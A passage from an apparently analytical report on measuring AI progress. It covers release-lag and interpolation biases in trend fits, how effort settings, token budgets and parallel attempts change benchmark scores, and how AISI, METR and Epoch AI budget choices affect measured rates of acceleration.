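The frontier's slope changed because the lead passed to a company with a different release lag, even though neither company changed its own lag or sped up its research. On a combined chart, L' therefore has to describe the lag of whichever company is leading. The slope returns to the true rate once the new leader has been ahead for a while, so the distortion is a jump or a pause, and it most biases a line fitted across it over a short period.

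### Release rhythm

Even with perfect dates, how often models are released can affect a fit. A least-squares line gives every model the same weight, so a period with twelve small releases affects the line more than a period with one large release. This makes no difference if progress is perfectly linear, because every point is on the same line, but it changes the fit if the pace of progress changes.

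In an invented example, capability rises by 3 points in the first year and 15 in the second. Both developers follow this path exactly, with no lag, and each releases 14 models.

| Developer | Releases in the first year | Releases in the second year | Fit with one point per model | Fit after daily interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at the start and the end | every month | 10.0 points a year | 9.0 points a year |
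| B | at the start and every month | at the end only | 8.0 points a year | 9.0 points a year |

A looks a quarter faster than B because most of A's models come from the fast year and most of B's from the slow one. Interpolation removes the difference by giving each month the same weight, however many models came out in it. The analyst joins neighbouring releases with straight lines, reads off a score for every day, and fits a line through the daily scores.

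Carrying the latest record forward unchanged until the next release also weights each day equally, but it introduces a bias. The public record falls behind actual progress between releases, and it falls less far behind when releases are frequent. If capability rises by a steady 12 points a year, with releases every six months in the first year and every month in the second, a line through the carried-forward record rises by 13.5 points a year. Epoch AI says it uses interpolation, one of its four ways of preparing the data, because otherwise a faster cadence "mechanically looks like faster progress".

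Interpolation assumes that progress between two releases was steady. It worked in the example because both developers released a model in month 12, just as the pace changed. If A's second model had come out in month 16, with 8 points, interpolation would have spread them evenly over the 16 months. The pace would seem to rise from 6 to 15 points a year, a factor of 2.5, when it really rose from 3 to 15. If a developer released models only at the start and the end, interpolation would show no acceleration.

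Interpolation also makes the sample look larger than it is. Two years of daily scores look like more than 700 observations but come from only 14 models, so an error margin that treats the days as independent will be far too narrow. Interpolation doesn't remove release lags either, because it connects the models at whatever dates the analyst gives them.

### Correcting for unknown lags

Development dates would solve the lag problem directly, but few are known. Better record-keeping may not help much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes tracking four milestones for each model: its announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and deployment by particular users. But none of these marks when the capability first existed. Using the few known development dates alongside release dates would bring back the problem of mixing the two.

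Analysts sometimes date a capability rather than the exact model they tested. OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before METR could test them, so METR tested the closest models still available and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. It relied on OpenAI's claim that the replacements performed equally well. Using a development date requires a similar judgment about an earlier internal version, but outsiders have no scores for that version and usually no claim from the developer that it performed as well as the released one.

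Another option is to fit a separate trend for each developer. This removes the jumps that occur when a different developer takes the lead, and it assumes only that the developer's own lag has stayed roughly constant. The drawbacks are that each fit uses fewer models and the resulting rate applies to only one company. Exact scores can also be hard to get. Anthropic publishes its AECI scores as a chart, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to extract the values from the image. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as about eight points on one Anthropic chart and about seven on another. It also suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview earlier in its development than previous models, which would break the constant-lag assumption at the point where the series jumps.

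That leaves an honest range. If W is the time between the first and last releases and c is the largest plausible change in lag, in either direction, the true rate is between

score gain / (W + c) and score gain / (W − c)

If two models' release lags can differ by up to 60 days (c = 60), the measured rate of 14.9 points a year from o1-mini to Fable 5 could be anywhere from 13.6 to 16.5. The rate of 15.8 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, measured over a shorter window, could be anywhere from 13.7 to 18.7. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were released 61 days apart, so their development gap could be anywhere from 1 to 121 days, which makes the range of possible rates too wide to be useful.

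Choosing c is the weak step. Outside testing dates are of limited help because they give only a minimum for a model's lag, and setting a range also requires a maximum. The bound on shrinking helps a little because the lag cannot have fallen by more than the first model's lag. A good upper limit on that lag therefore also limits how much the chart can have overstated the rate.

For a series of many models, an analyst could draw a plausible lag for each one at random, shift the dates, refit the line and repeat thousands of times. METR did this for other sources of error in its forecast of one-month time horizons, running 10,000 random perturbations for each, including the choice of tasks, runs and models, the weighting, and the human times. It did not perturb the dates. Resampling the models captures some of the scatter from random lags, but it can't detect a lag that drifts, since a steady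 drift leaves the points on a straight line with the wrong slope. Drawing each model's lag independently would also miss a drift, so the lags need to shrink over the series in some simulations and grow in others.

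## How reasoning effort and token budgets change a score

Exact dates would correct only the time axis of a progress chart. The scores depend on inference compute, which users and evaluators influence through an effort setting. Evaluators also cap tokens, time and the number of attempts.

### What an effort setting does

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through its weights. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. Switching to another model changes the weights, while changing the effort setting only changes how much work the same model does on each turn.

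According to Anthropic, the effort setting in Claude models affects everything the model writes, including ordinary text, reasoning and tool calls (commands to other software, such as a search engine). At low effort, Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls. It may also skip reasoning on simple problems, which Anthropic says it rarely does at high or max effort. A wrong answer at low effort can therefore result from a skipped search as well as from skipped reasoning.

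### How models learn to respond to it

The reasoning-effort setting often reaches the model as a short instruction in the prompt, such as "Reasoning effort: low". The instruction works because the developer has trained the model to respond to it. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* reviews how the developers of several openly published models did this training.

One method is reinforcement learning with a price on length. On problems whose answers a program can check, each attempt earns a reward of roughly

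reward = correctness − λ × tokens used

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of a token. The developer sets a high price when the prompt asks for low effort and a low price when it asks for high effort. Suppose another 10,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 to the expected reward. At 0.002 per thousand tokens the checking costs 0.02, so training encourages it. At 0.01 per thousand it costs 0.10, so training discourages it. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model along these lines, with effort as a number between 0 and 1, but has not published the exact formula.

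Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples that pair each effort label with answers of the desired length. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium setting partly on answers that an OpenAI model wrote at medium effort. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, then trained a single model to imitate them. On simple checkable tasks, a specialist scored −1 for exceeding its token budget, compared with 0 for a wrong answer.

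DeepSeek V4's highest setting adds an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". DeepSeek also trained that mode with a milder length penalty and more room to reason. Raschka points out that the same words would not have the same effect on another model.

Training also affects how much a model gains from extra tokens. According to Raschka, Moonshot reported that training under a fixed token budget can make a model overfit to short solutions and benefit less from longer reasoning. To avoid this with Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated between training phases with and without the budget.

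### Limits that the evaluator sets

An effort setting changes how the model works, whereas a token budget cuts it off whether or not it has finished. Evaluators can use both at once. The main tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a high effort setting, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens for each call to the model and a separate budget of 5 to 30 million tokens for the whole attempt.

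Such a large total includes both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent works in steps, and at each step it rereads the record of its earlier ones. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. That is four times the limit on reasoning per call, so most of the tokens probably come from rereading. When the record grows too long, the software can replace the older part with a summary, which is called context compaction.

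A time limit has a similar effect, but the result also depends on the hardware. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has fixed time limits, and Anthropic notes that a model completes fewer steps if its servers are slow. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 on this test at high effort, although it used max effort for most other tests. It also chose high effort for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, because the model sometimes exceeded the token limit at higher settings.

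The evaluator also decides how many answers a model may submit. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, the share of tasks with at least one correct answer rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. They had removed the multiple-choice questions, since a model with unlimited submissions could have found the right answers by guessing.

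The software around a model also affects its score. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 57.9% with web search and code execution, both at max effort. An analyst who compares one model's score with tools to another's without them could mistake the gain from tools for progress between models.

### Capability curves

In March 2026, AISI published results suggesting that modest token limits understated what models could do on cybersecurity tasks. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI then tried larger budgets in other fields. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, using the same software throughout. They also included existing data from two AISI cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

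In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it got no feedback, and in the other five it received the score of each submission. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

For every attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The curve shows the average score the attempts had reached by each budget of t tokens, so one long run also gives a score for every smaller budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens.

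The table shows the average gain when the token budget rises from the largest in common use to the one used in the study. For the first two benchmarks, the largest budget in common use is an estimate, because their leaderboards limit time or steps instead of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
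| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

The software gains look small here because the comparison starts from a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. It does not specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. Most of the improvement evidently comes before 7 to 16 million tokens, so evaluators who use budgets at the high end of common practice capture it, but those who stop at 1 million miss it.

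AISI's cybersecurity suite has 71 short tasks in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues call further growth weak if a model's success rate is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget tested. All ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

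By contrast, on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, which it can't do in a medical conversation. Other possible reasons include missing knowledge, an AI grader that doesn't give better answers higher scores, and unsuitable software.

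These curves can never fall, because each attempt keeps its best score even if the model later submits a worse answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. A user who can't tell which answer was best would get worse results than the curve shows.

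At small budgets the curves may instead be too low, since a model told to keep its work short can work differently. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped the small open model Qwen3-14B after 512 tokens on 500 exam questions. Asking it beforehand to be concise and give a usable answer early raised its accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. The same request made no clear difference when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

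### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

To see how many tokens a task needs, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. It found a power law,

tokens needed = c × (human time)^a

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

If a task that takes a person time t needs c·t^a tokens, then a budget of B tokens is enough for tasks that take a person up to (B/c)^(1/a). The model runs out of tokens on longer tasks. These failures lower its success curve for long tasks and shorten its measured time horizon, even if it could have finished some of them with more tokens. For example, *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million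 tokens.

By this formula, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens makes the longest task that fits within it 20 to 70 times as long. AISI measured a smaller, sixfold increase on the cybersecurity suite, where one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens, so part of the extra budget goes to attempts that fail anyway. AISI also finds that the measured doubling time depends on the budget.

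The exponent is less certain than the general pattern. AISI has tested only two fields, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The data also leave out tasks that no model solved within its limit, which removes the long tasks that need the most tokens and could make the exponent look too low. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. With an exponent of 1, the hour-long task would need only hundreds of thousands. The rule may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens, but AISI doesn't explain the difference.

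### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can give the whole budget to one attempt or divide it among several. In one long attempt (serial compute) the model can build on its earlier work and correct mistakes. With several separate attempts (parallel compute), one that goes wrong early doesn't affect the rest. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

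1 − (1 − p)^k

But dividing the budget also lowers p, each attempt's chance of success. Suppose one attempt with all the tokens succeeds half the time. If an attempt with a tenth of the tokens succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, so dividing helps. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance is 40%, and the single long attempt is better.

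McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs this way and found large differences between benchmarks. HealthBench has no pass mark, so they counted an above-median answer as a success.

| Benchmark | One attempt with the full budget | At least one success in ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
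| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

On FrontierMath, three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did better with one long attempt even at the full budget.

The scores for ten attempts are achievable in practice only if someone can pick out the correct answer. That is realistic for code that comes with tests, but a patient with ten different answers to a medical question cannot tell which one best meets the doctors' criteria. HealthBench's 28-point gain is therefore mostly theoretical.

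Copies of a model can also work in parallel and share what they find, which avoids the problem of choosing. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, a benchmark that involves searching the web for obscure facts. Five cooperating copies of Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%, compared with 84.3% for one copy. They took a fifth of the time but used more tokens. A version in which one copy handed out the work and waited for the results scored 88.5%.

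### When more effort does not help

On some tasks, higher effort makes no difference or lowers the score. *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026) tested five models on more than 150 web research tasks. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort, 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49.9% at low effort to 47.9% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed level, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.5.

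Mühlbacher's explanation is that web research depends mainly on finding and judging sources, and that most models spend the extra reasoning doubting good findings or pursuing marginal ones. He gives no error margins, and with about 150 tasks, a drop of one or two points could be due to chance. The results do show that GPT-5 did not gain much from higher effort on these tasks.

A tight token limit can reverse the usual ranking of effort settings, so that lower effort scores higher. Carlon and colleagues let two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, finish reasoning about a question at low or medium effort. They then stopped a high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens and recorded the answer it favored. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate, mainly because the high-effort runs hadn't reached a conclusion. With enough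 tokens to finish, high effort could do better. An evaluator who raises the effort setting without raising the token limit may therefore lower a model's score.

Very high effort can also lower a score even without a tight token cap. Anthropic warns that its max setting sometimes leads to overthinking. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at max effort and $7,971 at high. Opus 4.8 did better at high effort, finishing with $5,787, compared with $2,992 at max. The newer model earned a final balance 27% lower than its predecessor's at high effort and 73% lower at max. Luck can make a simulated year go well or badly, so the exact sizes of these gaps may not be reliable.

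### "High" is not a fixed amount

Effort settings have no common scale across models. "High" is the top of three levels in gpt-oss, the middle of three in Kimi K3, and third from the top in Opus 4.8. FutureSearch, the company that published Mühlbacher's tests, notes that some developers have offered a cap on reasoning tokens instead of an effort scale.

The same effort label can also mean different things on successive models from one developer. Anthropic made "high" the default for Opus 4.8 and says this setting uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as Opus 4.7's default. *Claude Opus 4.8 — API & Prompting Reference*, a secondary guide, lists Opus 4.7's default in Anthropic's coding tool as "extra high". If that is the default Anthropic meant, "high" on the newer model uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as "extra high" on the older one. Comparing both at "high" would then give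 the newer model more compute and count the benefit as progress. Using each model's default doesn't solve the problem either, because Anthropic later lowered the default to "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5.

The system card for Opus 4.8 shows how much the choice of effort setting can affect a comparison. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% at max effort and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, a gain of about five points. But Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort only matched Opus 4.7 at max, so comparing those settings shows no gain in score, but far fewer tokens used. The effort settings may also change for a single model. Anthropic says they may have changed slightly between its MCP Atlas test and the public release, so some scores may not be exactly reproducible.

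Counting tokens is a better basis for comparison, though not a perfect one. Model families divide text into tokens differently, and newer models needed fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues examined. They recommend comparing models under the same rules across a wide range of budgets. Published scores seldom allow this. Of 61 sources the researchers checked, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no step limit.

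## How the choice of budget changes the measured rate

A capability curve shows a model's score at each amount of inference compute. Calculating a rate of progress requires a single score per model, so the analyst has to pick a point on each curve. The *fixed-budget rule* gives every model the same compute budget, while the *best-setting rule* uses whichever setting produces each model's highest score.

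Developers tend to report a model's results at its best setting when they announce it. OpenAI introduced an Extra High effort setting with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and ran every evaluation in the announcement at that setting. Anthropic also uses each model's highest-scoring setting when it compares its own models. A fixed budget suits an evaluator who wants to separate improvement in the models from growth in spending.

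Giving both models the same effort label satisfies neither rule. At medium effort on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than GPT-5.1-Codex while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. Comparing them at medium effort therefore gives the newer model less compute and probably understates its advantage at an equal budget.

### Adding the budget to the trend line

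A formula with four constants is enough to show how the rules differ:

S = a + b·t + c·log C + d·t·log C

S is the score, t is time in years, and C is the budget as a multiple of a baseline. The logarithm is base 10, so log C is 0 at the baseline, 1 at ten times the baseline and 2 at a hundred times. At the baseline budget, the score starts at a and rises by b points a year. A tenfold budget adds c points at the start, and this gain grows by d points each year.

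Take the invented values b = 8, c = 3 and d = 2. Relative to the first model at the baseline, the scores are:

| | Baseline budget | Ten times the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 3 |
| Model one year later | 8 | 13 |

Measured progress is 8 points a year if both models get the baseline budget, and 10 if both get ten times as much. If the budget grows tenfold during the year, the comparison runs from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and measured progress is 13 points. Those 13 points include 3 that the first model would also have gained from the larger budget.

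At a fixed budget C, the measured rate is b + d·log C. If d is zero, the rate is b at every budget. A larger budget then raises the line without changing its slope, just as a constant release lag only shifts it sideways. If d is positive, a larger fixed budget gives a faster measured rate.

If new models were only more efficient, d would be zero. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, considers the case where new models do the same things as old ones for proportionally less spending. The new models' curves then have the same shape as the old ones but sit further left on a logarithmic spending scale. If the spending needed falls by a factor of 10^e each year, then S = a + c·(log C + e·t), which is the formula above with b = c·e and d = 0. A positive d means that newer models also gain more from each tenfold increase in spending. METR sees some reason to believe this, because new models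 reach certain scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any level of spending.

McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks to find the source of the gains. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solved it. Newer generations reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on five. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while those of later models generally kept rising to larger budgets, which is the pattern a positive d produces. On HealthBench, where extra tokens hardly help, c and d are both close to zero.

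A positive d has an odd consequence under the best-setting rule. Suppose the budget grows tenfold every year, so that log C equals t. The formula becomes

S = a + (b + c)·t + d·t²

and the invented values give gains of 13 points in the first year, 17 in the second and 21 in the third. Progress appears to accelerate, although it is perfectly steady at any fixed budget. If the budget instead stops growing after two years, the third year's gain is only 12 points, and progress appears to slow down sharply.

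Real curves follow the formula only over a limited range. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the solutions of four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It found that more tokens improved the solutions throughout this range, but that the gain from each further tenfold step eventually shrank. Assuming a constant c is therefore reasonable for one tenfold step but probably overstates the gain over three. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, a new model that already gets 95% at the baseline can gain at most 5 points from a larger budget, while an older model at 60% can gain much more. In that case d is negative, and the larger fixed budget gives the slower rate.

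### Two rates from AISI's cyber tasks

AISI has measured how the rate depends on the budget for its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks. It estimated each model's 80% time horizon at different token budgets by fitting a penalised logistic curve to token-censored success rates, which count a success only if the model achieved it within the budget. The penalty discourages extreme curve parameters, which the fit can otherwise produce when a model fails very few tasks. AISI then fitted a trend through the horizons of frontier models only.

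For models released over the preceding year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the smaller-budget trend kept that pace over the past year, the doubling time at the larger budget would be 4.7 / 1.6, or about 2.9 months. Horizons would then grow about 17-fold a year at 50 million tokens and about sixfold at 2.5 million.

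The budget also changes the level of the measured horizon. At the frontier, AISI puts the 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. This sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7), or 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. For comparison, METR (2026), in a post on the limitations of time horizons, puts its own historical error bars at a factor of about two in each direction.

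An evaluator who changes the budget partway through a series can therefore create an apparent burst of progress. Suppose two frontier models come out three months apart, and the evaluator raises the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens between them. At the old budget, the horizon would have grown by 0.6 doublings. The published figures show 3.4 doublings, or one about every 26 days. The pace drops back from the next model onwards, and a reader who doesn't know the budget changed might look for a breakthrough in the second model. The evaluator can avoid this by counting only the successes the new model achieved within 2.5 million tokens, which needs no new runs.

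METR points out that this shortcut, cutting off a long run, is equivalent to a run with a small budget only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how many tokens it expects to have. A model that expects 50 million tokens may use the first few million to explore, and would score better at 2.5 million if it expected only that many. If newer models plan ahead more in this way, some of AISI's 60% comes from the cut-off. METR considers it unclear how large the effect is in practice.

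Time horizons are hard to estimate at large token budgets because strong models solve most of the task suite. METR's review quotes AISI as saying that it kept the small cap because without it "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". An estimate at 50 million tokens must then depend on the few tasks that strong models still fail. AISI also finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so the choice of tasks could change a slope that comes from only a year of frontier models.

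The 60% figure also can't apply to a much longer period. At the doubling times above, the larger-budget horizon gains about 1.5 doublings a year on the smaller-budget one. The gap is 2.8 doublings now, so it was about 1.3 a year ago and would have been zero about 22 months ago. Before that, the larger budget would have given the shorter horizon, which is impossible because every success within 2.5 million tokens also counts within 50 million. The two rates must therefore have differed less in earlier years, and a year of data can't show whether the current difference will last.

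### How METR sets its budgets

METR aims for a budget large enough that a larger one would make little difference. Its 2025 paper on time horizons described token limits high enough for each model "to reach a plateau in success rate". In principle, the fixed-budget and best-setting rules then give the same score. If GPT-4 stops improving after a few hundred thousand tokens, for instance, it will score the same with 30 million.

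The plateau moves to larger budgets as models improve. Under AISI's power law, a task that takes a person eight times as long needs about four to eight times as many tokens. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and METR's budget has to grow almost as fast to stay sufficient. A budget that was more than enough for one generation of models could cut off the next generation's attempts at the longest tasks, which would make the measured trend too flat.

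Judging by the available figures, METR's token budgets appear to have been ample in late 2025. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to that point, and estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The budget was higher partly because the OpenAI interface METR used did not let it request several replies in one call, so its software used more tokens per action. METR warns that comparing token counts between models can be misleading for this reason. Its results page does not list token limits for individual models.

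METR checks whether a token budget is large enough by recalculating the horizon at each smaller budget, counting runs still unfinished at that point as failures. If the horizon stops rising well before the cap, more tokens would probably not have helped. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest. Some models' horizons jumped just before the cap, but METR attributes this to a reminder to submit a solution, which models receive when they are nearly out of tokens.

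A flat curve can also come from software that prevents a model from using its tokens well. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex program and a simple program with context compaction instead. Neither seemed to help, and the estimated horizon fell below an hour with Codex. METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, so this comparison is approximate.

Several differences between the tests could explain why METR found a plateau while AISI found that cyber scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI told models whether they had succeeded, so a model that hadn't could use its remaining tokens to keep trying. In METR's test, a model has to decide when to submit without that feedback. AISI's data also include several models from 2026. METR's check on a model from November 2025 can't show that the same budget is enough for a model with a horizon of 16 hours. Under the power law, increasing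 the horizon from 2.7 hours to 16 would move a plateau at 5 million tokens to between 17 and 30 million, close enough to the old cap to be a concern.

Changes other than the budget have also affected METR's rate. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, making the slope 26% steeper. AISI's change of budget had more than twice that effect, though on different tasks and over a shorter period. METR also replaced its testing software in January 2026, and two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. METR attributes only a small share of the revision to the software change.

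### Epoch's test for acceleration

Larger budgets have coincided with an apparent acceleration across the field. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

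Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of models can create or hide a bend in the trend. The first version used only frontier records. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the latest record forward or by interpolating between records.

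It then fitted eight curves to each version. One was a straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which could differ in level and slope. A third was a line that could bend at one date if the data justified it. The other five were smooth curves that can steepen over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

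A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how far its predictions were from later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this. Epoch chose its main criterion, the error over the following six months, in advance. It also checked whether a different curve would have won after removing single observations, or blocks of 10% in the daily data.

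On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch is confident that progress accelerated but can't give a precise growth rate. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

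WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line predicted the data best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

### Is the acceleration an effect of inference compute?

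These results may mean that models improved at much the same underlying pace and simply began to use more compute per answer. The timing is consistent with this, as is the WeirdML result, since that benchmark's tight limits leave models less room to use more compute. But Epoch AI points out that developers also began using much more reinforcement learning in the same few months. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and this training works best, so better training would produce much the same pattern.

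The limits that Epoch describes for WeirdML apply to submissions and tools, so a reasoning model can still think at length before each of its five attempts. If longer thinking alone had caused the acceleration, some acceleration should have appeared in WeirdML. Its absence fits better with training or long stretches of work with tools being the main cause, but a year of earlier data is too little to place much weight on this result.

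The jump and the faster slope need separate explanations. In the formula, a one-time increase in compute immediately raises the score by c·log C. In Epoch AI's later ECI data, which run to 1 September 2026, the trend for reasoning models is at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, 4.7 points above the trend for non-reasoning models at 132.6. The two versions of Qwen3-235B that Alibaba released in July 2025, one that writes out its reasoning and one that doesn't, differ by a similar 5.7 points. The two versions also had different training, so the gap is an upper estimate of what longer answers contribute, but inference compute is still a plausible cause of much of the jump.

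The slope stays higher only if compute per answer keeps growing or newer models gain more from it. OpenAI's Pro versions allow a rough test because they use more compute per answer than the standard versions. Epoch's table contains five pairs of Pro and standard versions.

| Model | ECI, standard version | ECI, Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
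| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

The gap between the Pro and standard versions' scores has grown, as expected if d is positive. From o3 to GPT-5.5, the standard versions improved by 11.4 points a year and the Pro versions by 13.9, treating both versions of a model as released on the standard version's date. The 90% intervals around most of these scores are three to six points wide, so the pattern is suggestive at best. OpenAI may also have given successive Pro versions more extra compute, in which case larger budgets explain some of the widening.

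Pro versions make up five of the thirteen reasoning models on Epoch's frontier. If they are removed, the standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 join the frontier, which then has eleven models. A line through these eleven rises 13.2 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the original thirteen. The highest-compute versions therefore account for about one of the eight points a year that separate reasoning from non-reasoning models. Growth in the standard versions' compute use could account for more of the gap, but this comparison can't measure that.

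The ECI record rose at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If budgets had grown quickly and each generation had also gained much more from them than the last, the line should have curved upwards, as in the invented example. It would have stayed straight if budgets grew steadily and each tenfold increase gave the same benefit, so that remains possible.

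Neither of the studies that vary the budget directly can test the break in 2024, because the oldest model in McFadyen and colleagues' work is o3, from April 2025, and AISI's 60% describes models released over the past year. A direct test would need non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024 at large budgets, and many of those would probably waste the extra tokens because they weren't trained to reason at length. Since the benefit of extra compute depends on training, it is difficult to assign the two separate shares. The most likely explanation is that inference compute contributed much of the jump and that better training contributed more than bigger budgets to the faster slope, though the evidence for the second claim is weaker.

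### When each rule misleads

A fixed budget is safest when every model's score levels off before the cap. If the newest models' scores are still rising at the cap, the measured rate is too low, and the error grows with each generation. AISI's 2.5-million-token trend has this problem. A very large fixed budget can also make the measured rate too low if it brings the best models close to a perfect score, because later models' scores then have little room to rise.

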